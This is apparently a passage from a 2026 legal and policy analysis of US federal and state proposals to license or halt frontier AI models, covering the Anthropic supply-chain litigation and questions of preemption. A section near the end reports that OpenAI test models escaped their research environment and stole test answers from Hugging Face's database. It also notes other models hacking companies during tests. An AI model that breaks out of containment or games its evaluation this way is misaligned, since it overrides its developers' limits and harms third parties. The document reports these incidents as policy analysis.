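The last two rows may understate current practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, likewise treats the federal framework as licensing in practice.

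The events of the summer partly support them. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after the government asked it to, and Anthropic promised officials more access to its models before release while Fable 5 was still offline. Any developer invited to a voluntary review will remember how quickly the Commerce Department acted in June. That puts strong pressure on developers, but it is not a licence in the legal sense, because no statute forbids a company to release a model that the reviewers dislike.

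Outsiders cannot tell how far the pressure goes, because the administration had not published the framework by mid-October. Conner lists basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to foreign testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

An informal system like this imposes many of the burdens of licensing with few of its protections. An agency that refuses a written application must normally give prompt notice and a brief reason, and the applicant can then sue. A company that gets a phone call from the White House has no formal decision to challenge in court. Even someone who dislikes licensing might therefore prefer a law like the MONITOR Act to the present arrangement.

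### Delay, large firms and a small agency

Opponents of licensing object first to the delay. A review of several months could use up much of a new model's lead over its rivals, and people who would benefit from the model have to wait too. The regulator can shorten the wait by following a model during training, as the resident evaluators in the SAFE AI Act might, so that most of the testing is done when the company applies. To avoid holding up repairs, Congress should also let companies release safety fixes at once and have them reviewed afterwards. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in about two weeks. If every changed version needed fresh approval, people would go on using the faulty model while officials examined the repaired one.

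Licensing may also entrench large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and assessors over far more customers. A threshold of 10^26 operations exempts nearly all small companies for now, though more of them will cross it as computing gets cheaper. Licensing companies instead of models would raise the barrier further. Under a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, with reapproval every 10 years, and high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework, which is not yet a bill, does not define "AI company". Jayapal wants to break up concentrated power, and her plan would separate AI models from cloud and chip businesses. But a start-up that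 needed a vote in Congress would be at a serious disadvantage to a company with an established lobbying office.

The entrenchment objection is most persuasive for open-weight models. A cautious regulator might approve a hosted model on condition that the developer can withdraw it, but refuse an open-weight model because nobody can withdraw it once it is released. Companies that sell access to hosted models would then lose some of their cheapest competitors. Yet the best reason for requiring approval is also that open-weight models can't be recalled, so no wording of the law will satisfy both sides. A reasonable compromise would be to require more of open-weight developers only for the few capabilities that could cause mass casualties.

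The remaining worry is that the agency will be too small to keep pace. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote that such a review binds companies only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Under the MONITOR Act, private assessors would do much of the work, but officials would still need enough expertise to know when an assessor was wrong.

### Dangers found after approval

Fable 5 is a warning against relying on approval alone. If Reuters' source was right that the government approved it before release, the testers either missed the bypass that Amazon reported two days later or did not think it was serious.

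Under a licensing law, the regulator could respond by suspending the licence. That would not help with models released before the law took effect or, if the licence covered only release, with models the developer used only internally. It also would not stop a thief running stolen weights, who would have no licence. The SAFE AI Act draft therefore combines advance testing with emergency orders.

The officials who approved a model may also be slow to admit a mistake. In 2004 David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, told the Senate that the office responsible for approving new drugs had an inherent conflict of interest when it judged their safety afterwards. He was testifying about Vioxx, a painkiller that was sold for five years before its maker withdrew it over heart attacks and strokes. If a regulator can both approve and halt AI models, it should give the decision to halt a model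 to different people from those who approved it.

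## The case against a new power to halt

Opponents of a new power to halt AI models fear that officials will use it too readily, and against the wrong companies. They also doubt that an order would stop a real emergency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made both arguments in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, about a week after the bill was introduced in July 2026.

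### Thierer's objections

Thierer thought it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion, and "far more likely" that officials would use it in the wrong ways. He said a mandated off switch for an information technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". But in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he told a House subcommittee that Congress needed to act promptly on AI.

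In 2010, members of Congress proposed an "internet kill switch" for severe cyber or national-security emergencies. According to Reason, they abandoned it partly because critics feared for free speech and partly because central control would create a single point of failure. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests. An off switch for an AI model has the same two weaknesses. A government could use it against critics, and a thief who gained access to the controls could switch off a model that power companies use. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves the controls with the company, which reduces the first risk more than the second.

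Thierer also worries about a "false baseline of safety". If the law requires a working off switch, a company may build one and stop there, instead of competing on safety. He points to commercial drones, where years of approvals and paperwork held American companies back while China came to dominate the market.

The drone example is a better argument against licensing than against a halting power. Drone companies had to get approval before they could fly, whereas a halting power places little burden on a company until officials use it. Lieu makes roughly this reply when he says his bill would not slow down how companies build their models. But the mere existence of the power could hurt American developers abroad. A Canadian hospital that remembers June 2026 knows that Washington can cut off its access overnight, and may prefer a model it can download and run itself.

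### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the best evidence for the fear of misuse. Until early 2026, the Pentagon treated the company as a trusted supplier. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Throughout that time, Anthropic's terms of use ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

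On 24 February Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The two threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Claude as too dangerous to buy and the second treated it as essential. President Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, over an hour before the deadline.

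Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One, in the military code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in the case under the military code. By then the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She permanently barred them from enforcing their directives and refused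 the government a seven-day delay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In October the government's appeal against her earlier preliminary injunction was still pending in the Ninth Circuit.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the supply-chain statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. The majority's evidence included one occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency. Lin had described what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the ordinary commercial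 model that Anthropic promptly helped to fix. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent.

The department had also skipped steps that the supply-chain statute requires before an exclusion. The majority called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

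Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own contracts.

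The appeal ruling gives opponents of a halting power a stronger argument than the designation itself. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that people have usually associated the supply-chain statute with hostile or compromised suppliers. Yet officials used it against an American company over a contract term, and judges let them. Much of the protection in the FRONTIER Act is procedural, including notice, written reasons and a hearing. If judges treat missing steps as harmless whenever an official cites national security, those procedures protect developers less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit might be stricter with a Commerce Secretary who halts a civilian product than with a Secretary of War choosing military suppliers, but developers could not be sure of that.

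### Whether a statute would restrain officials

Supporters of a statute reply that officials did all this without one. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the ban on Anthropic was lawless and that Congress should respond by legislating. The Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 relied on an existing export law. Officials who want to punish an AI company can already use procurement, export and sanctions law, and would keep those powers if every halting bill failed. But a new statute would only add to those powers unless it also limited them.

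Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the Act's emergency orders "the exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could suspend, restrict or put conditions on a developer's work with a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorise such an action unless it expressly referred to section 8. An order issued under any other power would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask the federal district court in Washington to block it.

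Congress can probably bind the President in this way. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, after Congress had declined to give him that power. A president might still claim independent authority as commander-in-chief, but that claim is weakest when Congress has expressly prohibited the action.

The clause is narrower than it looks, however, because it depends on the official's reason for acting. It would not have applied to the Pentagon's designation, which was based on distrust and a contract term. Its effect on the June order is harder to judge. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military-intelligence users, while other officials publicly stressed that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon. Section 8(l) applies if imminent catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason, so Anthropic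 could have quoted those officials in court. The government could have answered that it never expected 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but it would then have had to defend the shutdown while arguing that the danger was fairly small.

The clause would also do little about informal pressure. When the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, it issued no order that a judge could declare unenforceable.

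Congress could write a better clause that requires written reasons, a hearing and prompt court review for any federal order that takes a model away from the general public, whatever law the order relies on. Export officials could still stop a sale to a particular foreign army without that procedure. The clause would have covered the June order, and it would give people who distrust officials a reason to support a halting statute.

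### What an order can reach

A power to halt works best against a hosted model whose developer has staff, servers and money in the United States. For other models, Thierer's objection that "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems" is a strong one.

Rep. Ted Lieu conceded in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that his bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He left open the possibility of adding them to an alert system later.

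The FRONTIER Act also covers foreign developers, because its definition includes any company that trains a large enough model and operates in "foreign commerce". But a company in Beijing with no American offices, bank accounts or servers could ignore both the order and the fines. Officials would have to turn to intermediaries, such as an American cloud company that rents machines to the developer or an app store that carries its product. Cutting off access this way would put off casual users, but a criminal group would connect to a server abroad.

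These limits matter most when the danger is misuse. If criminals can download a model that does the same job, halting the hosted one mainly inconveniences honest users. Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are quickly catching up with the leading American ones, so halting an American model may delay misuse only until an open-weight model matches it. A few months could still be enough for the water utilities in the earlier example to repair their control systems.

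The limits matter much less when a developer's own model gets out of control. If an American company's model is breaking into other companies' computers, an order to that company addresses the source of the break-ins, even if a similar model exists in China.

An order is also useless if the developer cannot obey it. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out by changing the passwords on its own servers. The operators are already trying to stop it, so ordering them to do so would add nothing. The Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain shutdown controls therefore matters more than its emergency orders.

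### Hospitals, firms and defenders

When officials halt a model, the people who lose it have usually done nothing wrong. The June order took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from partners who were using it to find and fix security holes. Firms that built products on a halted model lose it too. Contractors that rely on Claude for federal work face legal risk and disruption because of the supply-chain ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

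The Pentagon gave itself much longer to adjust than the June order gave anyone. It barred contractors from using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work but required the company to keep supplying Claude to the department for up to six months, as Krumins and Ligon note. A hospital that uses a model to check drug doses might have only a few hours to adjust to a halt.

The Kill Switch Act gives such users some protection. Any order must be proportionate, and the company must, as far as practicable, tell users about it and how it might affect them. When the Department of Homeland Security writes the rules on shutdown capability, it must consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But the department only has to consider these matters, and users would hear about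 an order after the company had received it.

Congress could turn those considerations into duties. It could require developers to keep an earlier model ready to take over, maintain a list of customers whose work affects people's lives, and rehearse the switch with them once a year. Hospitals and power companies would need a plan for working without the model, or a contract with a second supplier. These preparations cost money, and smaller hospitals might need help paying for them, but they need most of them anyway, since a model can also fail because of a power cut or a bankruptcy.

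The FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to keep a fallback for a halted model, though the Secretary could exempt hospitals from an order. Compressed versions of the halted model are a natural choice of emergency backup because they are cheap to run, but the Act's rule on modified models might disable them too. An earlier model would normally remain available.

Some companies defending against cyberattacks may prefer a backup model that no official can switch off. Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own machines to counter the July break-in, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A halting power would give other companies one more reason to do the same, and an order could not reach those copies if they turned out to be dangerous.

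### Testing the triggers on the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released could find and exploit security flaws. It had deliberately weakened the models' tendency to refuse such work. They correctly worked out that Hugging Face held the answers to the test, found a way out of OpenAI's research environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and took the answers from its database. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

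Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and disclosed it the week before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the cause. This supports Thierer's doubts about speed, because an official who wanted to order a halt during the attack would first have had to find out whose model it was. Hugging Face repaired its systems and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

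Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents include deaths and large losses, but also loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. Loss of control has no casualty threshold. Thierer says that in the break-in, the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". If he is right, OpenAI could say that the model pursued the intended goal, a high test score, by means nobody wanted. The government would answer that stealing the answers was a goal in itself.

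The government would also have to overcome the bill's exclusion for testing. The bill excludes red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's database hardly fits that definition. But it also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. The unreleased model falls outside the bill regardless, because OpenAI was not offering it to others, and GPT-5.6 Sol may fail the revenue test. Roll Call (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would set rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. However, the U.S. House text lets the agency update only the definitions of companies and technology, so Congress would have to remove the testing exclusion.

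The FRONTIER Act fits the facts better. It covers internal use, and its list includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. The break-in did far less harm than the thresholds describe, but the Secretary would have to judge the risk from what the models might do next. Before OpenAI repaired its test environment, the Secretary could plausibly have found a material risk that the same models would break into a hospital network or a power grid. After the repairs, that finding would have been much harder to defend.

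AEGIS also lists cyberattacks and escapes. But OpenAI could have offered its repaired test environment as an alternative to a halt, and the government would then have had to show that the repairs were not enough.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) | AEGIS (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover an unreleased model? | No | Yes | Probably |
| Is this kind of event on the list? | Only if it falls outside structured testing | Yes | Yes |
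| What harm must officials show? | None, for loss of control | A present or impending risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | An imminent risk of similar size |
| Could officials have halted the models? | Probably not | Possibly, by a provisional order before the repairs | Probably not |

The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cited this incident when they introduced the bill, and by 6 August models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during security tests. An exclusion for testing could therefore leave out the kind of incident that Lieu uses to argue for passing the bill quickly. Opponents could reasonably add that better isolation of test environments would have helped more than a power to halt a model afterwards. That is a good argument for rules on testing, but a weak one against a power to halt models when isolation fails.

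### Liability, existing law and voluntary shutdown

Opponents of a new power would rather rely on the company's own judgement, backed by the threat of lawsuits. Liability covers harms far below the thresholds in the halting bills and leaves the decision to shut down with engineers who know the system. Officials also cannot use it to punish a critic without first persuading a court.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion, or 1% of its worth. The threat of lawsuits would therefore give it reason to spend only up to $1 billion on prevention, while the public would want it to spend up to $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap,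 though insurers would struggle to cover a loss of that size.

Existing law offers some ways to stop a model as well as to claim damages. The eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to halt further testing of advanced models, which they can do without a new statute. Other laws are poorly suited to stopping a model. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims seek an injunction, but it mostly applies to people who access a computer intentionally. OpenAI did not intend its models to enter Hugging Face's systems, so Hugging Face would have had trouble using that law, and it chose to cooperate with OpenAI instead.

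Voluntary action partly worked in July, when OpenAI tightened the security of its test environment even though this slowed its research. A company has good reasons to stop a model that is attacking strangers, and can usually do so faster than any official. Voluntary action fails when the company does not believe there is a danger. Amodei may well have been right about Fable 5 in June, but under a purely voluntary system a chief executive who was wrong could refuse in the same way.

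## Whether US states should keep their own powers

States passed laws on frontier AI before Congress did, and the federal bills differ on how much of that authority the states should keep.

People who want one national decision-maker cite its national reach, its access to secret evidence, and the harm that one state can do to others. If an Ohio judge orders the San Francisco company to disable a function, and the company cannot reliably tell which users are in Ohio, it has to disable the function nationwide. State attorneys general are mostly elected and often run for higher office, so suing an unpopular company brings them publicity, while much of the harm from a mistake falls on other states.

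Defenders of state power reply that the federal government might not act at all. When he signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, one Secretary, who serves the president, would hold the power to halt a model and could decline to use it. State officials answer to different voters and belong to both parties. Pritzker is a Democrat, and Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models.

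A state can order a halt that federal officials refused to order, but it cannot lift one that they imposed, so no governor could have brought Fable 5 back in June. Letting states halt models therefore makes missed dangers less likely but mistaken halts more likely. Suppose federal officials ignore a real danger, and each of the 50 states independently has a 5% chance of halting the model. The chance that at least one does so is about 92%. But if each state also has a 1% chance of halting a safe model, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is about 39%. Attorneys general consult and copy one another, so the real figures would be lower, but the trade-off remains. Whether it is worth making depends on how far one state's order reaches and how soon somebody can correct it.

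### What the three state laws allow

California, New York and Illinois have very similar laws on frontier AI developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls them a de facto national standard. As of December 2026, only California's is in force, and none of the three expressly lets an official or a judge halt a model because it is dangerous.

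| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
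| Who can sue for the penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Express power to halt a dangerous model | None | None | None |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

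The state may still learn of a danger late, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under SB 53. The San Francisco company might not have to report the attacks on water utilities either until they caused mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

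SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against any unlawful business practice, which could include breaking a published safety framework. If the framework committed the company to withdrawing a model above some level of danger, an order to follow it would in effect require a halt. The company would argue that legislators chose a penalty for this violation and left out injunctions, which the same Act expressly provides for employees who suffer retaliation. The vetoed SB 1047 would have avoided that argument by directly giving the attorney general the power to seek an injunction.

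New York's legislature also removed an injunction power from the RAISE Act. An earlier version, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), let the attorney general seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. The current version, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427. Violations* (2026), provides only for penalties, at a tenth of those amounts. However, New York will receive incident reports sooner than California, because its 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*.

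The RAISE Act has one rule that resembles a licence. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of who owns it and whom to contact. But the state does not judge the model's safety before accepting the statement. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, so a company could stay unregistered for a year by paying $365,000 plus the fees it owed.

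The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same filing rule and adds annual independent audits from 2028. The attorney general would learn from an audit whether a company had followed its safety framework, but the remedy for breaking it would still be a penalty.

California and Illinois also displace their own cities' rules. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that is "specifically related" to how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Older rules would survive, as would general ones on zoning or noise. Illinois goes further by making the regulation of frontier models an exclusive state power, regardless of when a local rule was adopted or whether it concerns catastrophic risk. State legislators who object when Congress overrides them have evidently accepted the case for a single decision-maker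 within their own states.

The three laws also partly address the complaint about duplicate paperwork. Each provides for state officials to designate a federal reporting rule that is at least equivalent to the state's own. A developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's rule too, though New York still requires a copy of each report. This arrangement would spare companies from filing three separate sets of forms without taking away any state's authority.

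### Injunctions under older state law

An attorney general who wants to halt a model today has to rely mainly on older law, such as consumer-protection statutes and public nuisance, neither of which requires proof that 50 people are about to die. Consumer-protection statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices and commonly let the attorney general ask for an injunction. *Public nuisance* is a common-law claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole public shares, such as the use of a river, and a court can order the defendant to end the interference.

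Florida is the most ambitious example. Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, and on 28 September he asked a judge in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. Among other things, he wants the company to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. With the second request, he is in effect asking a local judge to create a licensing system for one company. Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) notes that he also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance.

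The Florida attorney general's burden of proof may be fairly light. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), he argues that when a Florida statute expressly authorises injunctions, the state need only show that it will probably win. On that reading, he would not have to prove irreparable harm, which a federal plaintiff normally must. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A judge might take that as a reason not to intervene, although a company can end a voluntary pause at any time.

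The larger difficulty is that the order Uthmeier wants does not match the wrong he alleges. If OpenAI misled customers about safety, the natural remedy is to stop the misleading claims and require warnings. An order halting research in San Francisco would have to rest on the nuisance theory, and some courts have become wary of extending nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it thought nuisance law was unsuited to regulating how a company makes and sells a lawful product.

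Courts have granted much narrower orders. In April a San Francisco judge, Harold Kahn, ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account locked for about three weeks. His former girlfriend had sued the week before, saying that he had used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). Although this was a private suit, it shows that a state court can restrict a dangerous use within days without affecting anyone else's access.

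State attorneys general won an order against Character.AI that protected users' data but did not halt its chatbot. Kentucky had sued the company in January, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called the first such case by a state. By October the company was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general filed a notice about its safety and privacy problems (National Law Review, *Privacy Tip #512*, 2026). The bankruptcy court then ordered the appointment of an ombudsman to review the planned sale of users' private conversations (Alaska Native News, *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

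The states that want to stop OpenAI's testing are asking for far more, and they are asking several judges at once. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general each sued in their own state's courts on 14 October. One judge could therefore order a halt even if the other seven had refused to.

### The federal campaign against state laws

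Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365, which set up a process to discourage, challenge and potentially preempt them, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

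The federal government first intervened against a state AI law in Colorado, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's 2024 law addresses discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It requires companies that make or use algorithms for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending to disclose information and guard against biased results. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the federal government asked to join the case on 24 April. The Justice Department objected that the law exempts algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

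Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined his opponents in asking for a pause because legislators might rewrite the law before it took effect on 30 June. A magistrate judge granted the pause in late April. The order barred the state from penalising or investigating any violation that occurred up to 14 days after the court's decision on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The challengers got the delay they wanted without the court ruling the law unconstitutional.

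In a similar suit, xAI tried to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of people. A federal court refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, so the law stayed in force (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026).

The midterm elections may lead to more fights of this kind. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

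### Preemption in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors started with a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. That discussion draft, released in June, would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the ban to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most, and warned that developing a model would be hard to distinguish from deploying it.

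Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act has no expiry date but covers fewer subjects. The U.S. House of Representatives text would bar any state "or political subdivision of a State" from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. The audit category includes any requirement to get approval before releasing a model, if it relates to catastrophic risk. Neither a state nor a city could therefore pass its own version of the MONITOR Act.

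That list does not include a power to halt a model already on sale. A state legislature could argue that it remained free to create one, and the company would have to persuade a judge that the federal scheme implicitly overrode the state's power.

The word "new" is also unclear. If it means obligations that a state adds after the federal law passes, the three existing state laws would stay in force. If it means obligations beyond those in federal law, the federal law might override much of the RAISE Act. Congress could settle the question in one sentence, and it should, because otherwise companies will spend years litigating it.

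Section 9 would also leave a gap for smaller developers. The federal duties would apply only above the computing threshold for frontier models, but the ban on state rules would protect developers of any AI model. If a smaller company found a way to build a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, states could not require it to disclose the risks, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't either.

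The bill would still let states protect minors, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. Most of the claims against OpenAI would probably survive under those exceptions, though the bill would be more likely to block an order to stop training a model than an order to keep children off ChatGPT.

The later proposals would leave states more power. The revised FRONTIER Act, as Lau and colleagues describe it, and the draft SAFE AI Act would both set a *federal floor*, a national minimum that states could exceed. But it can be hard to judge which law is stronger when a state law is stricter in some respects and looser in others. California's 15-day reporting deadline is looser than the 72-hour deadline in the July bill, but its duty to follow a published framework might be just as strict. Comparing the laws rule by rule would leave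 more state rules in force than comparing each law as a whole.

Calvin says Anthropic's AEGIS draft is meant to prevent orders like those the eight states are seeking, which would limit the states' own powers. But the draft bars only other federal officials from ordering halts, so it could prevent state orders only through its treatment of state law.

### What states would gain by opting in

The July FRONTIER Act would let states help enforce the federal rules. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the incident reports that developers send to the Commerce Department, and large developers' quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. They could also receive the licensed assessors' reports on the very largest companies. California would gain from this because the federal definition of an incident includes loss of control even when nobody is hurt.

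The state attorney general could sue a developer that broke the reporting or assessment rules, seeking up to $1 million per violation per day and an injunction to make it comply. The state would normally have to first notify the US Attorney General, who could join the case. The state could not sue if the federal government had already sued over the same violations. If the federal government sued later, the overlapping part of the state's case would stop, and would resume only if the court dismissed the federal claims without a binding decision on the merits.

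Suppose California sues the San Francisco company for hiding the water attacks, and two weeks later the US Attorney General files his own suit. California has to wait, however slowly the federal lawyers proceed. If they accept a small penalty in a binding judgment, California probably cannot continue. The rule spares the company two trials over one failure, but it also lets an administration friendly to a developer take over a strong case and settle it cheaply. Limiting the stay to 60 days, unless the federal government is actively pursuing an injunction, would reduce that risk.

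Opting in would give a state almost no power to halt a model. Only the Secretary could issue an emergency order, and only the US Attorney General could sue to enforce one. The one exception is that a state attorney general could ask a judge to enforce the ban on large developers operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file in Washington. The company could end such a halt by filing the statement and paying the fee.

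### When a state court halts a model that Washington has cleared

Suppose the July bill has become law. The Commerce Secretary issues a provisional order against the San Francisco company and rescinds it once the company installs a filter. A week later, criminals get past the filter and shut down a pumping station in Toledo. Ohio's attorney general sues in a local court for public nuisance. The judge orders the company to stop the model from running code for anyone until an independent laboratory approves the filter.

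The company would first cite the "exclusive means" clause in section 8, but that clause restrains only federal officials. The company could also argue that only the federal court in Washington may review emergency orders, but that would not help because no such order is in force for the Ohio judge to review.

Under Section 9, the judge's ban on running code would stand because it does not concern disclosure, auditing or reporting. The requirement for the laboratory's approval looks like the outside verification that states may not require. Ohio would argue that it is enforcing nuisance law, which applies to everyone, and the company would reply that this order applies only to an AI developer. The judge could avoid the dispute by dropping the approval requirement and ordering the company to block the attack used in Toledo.

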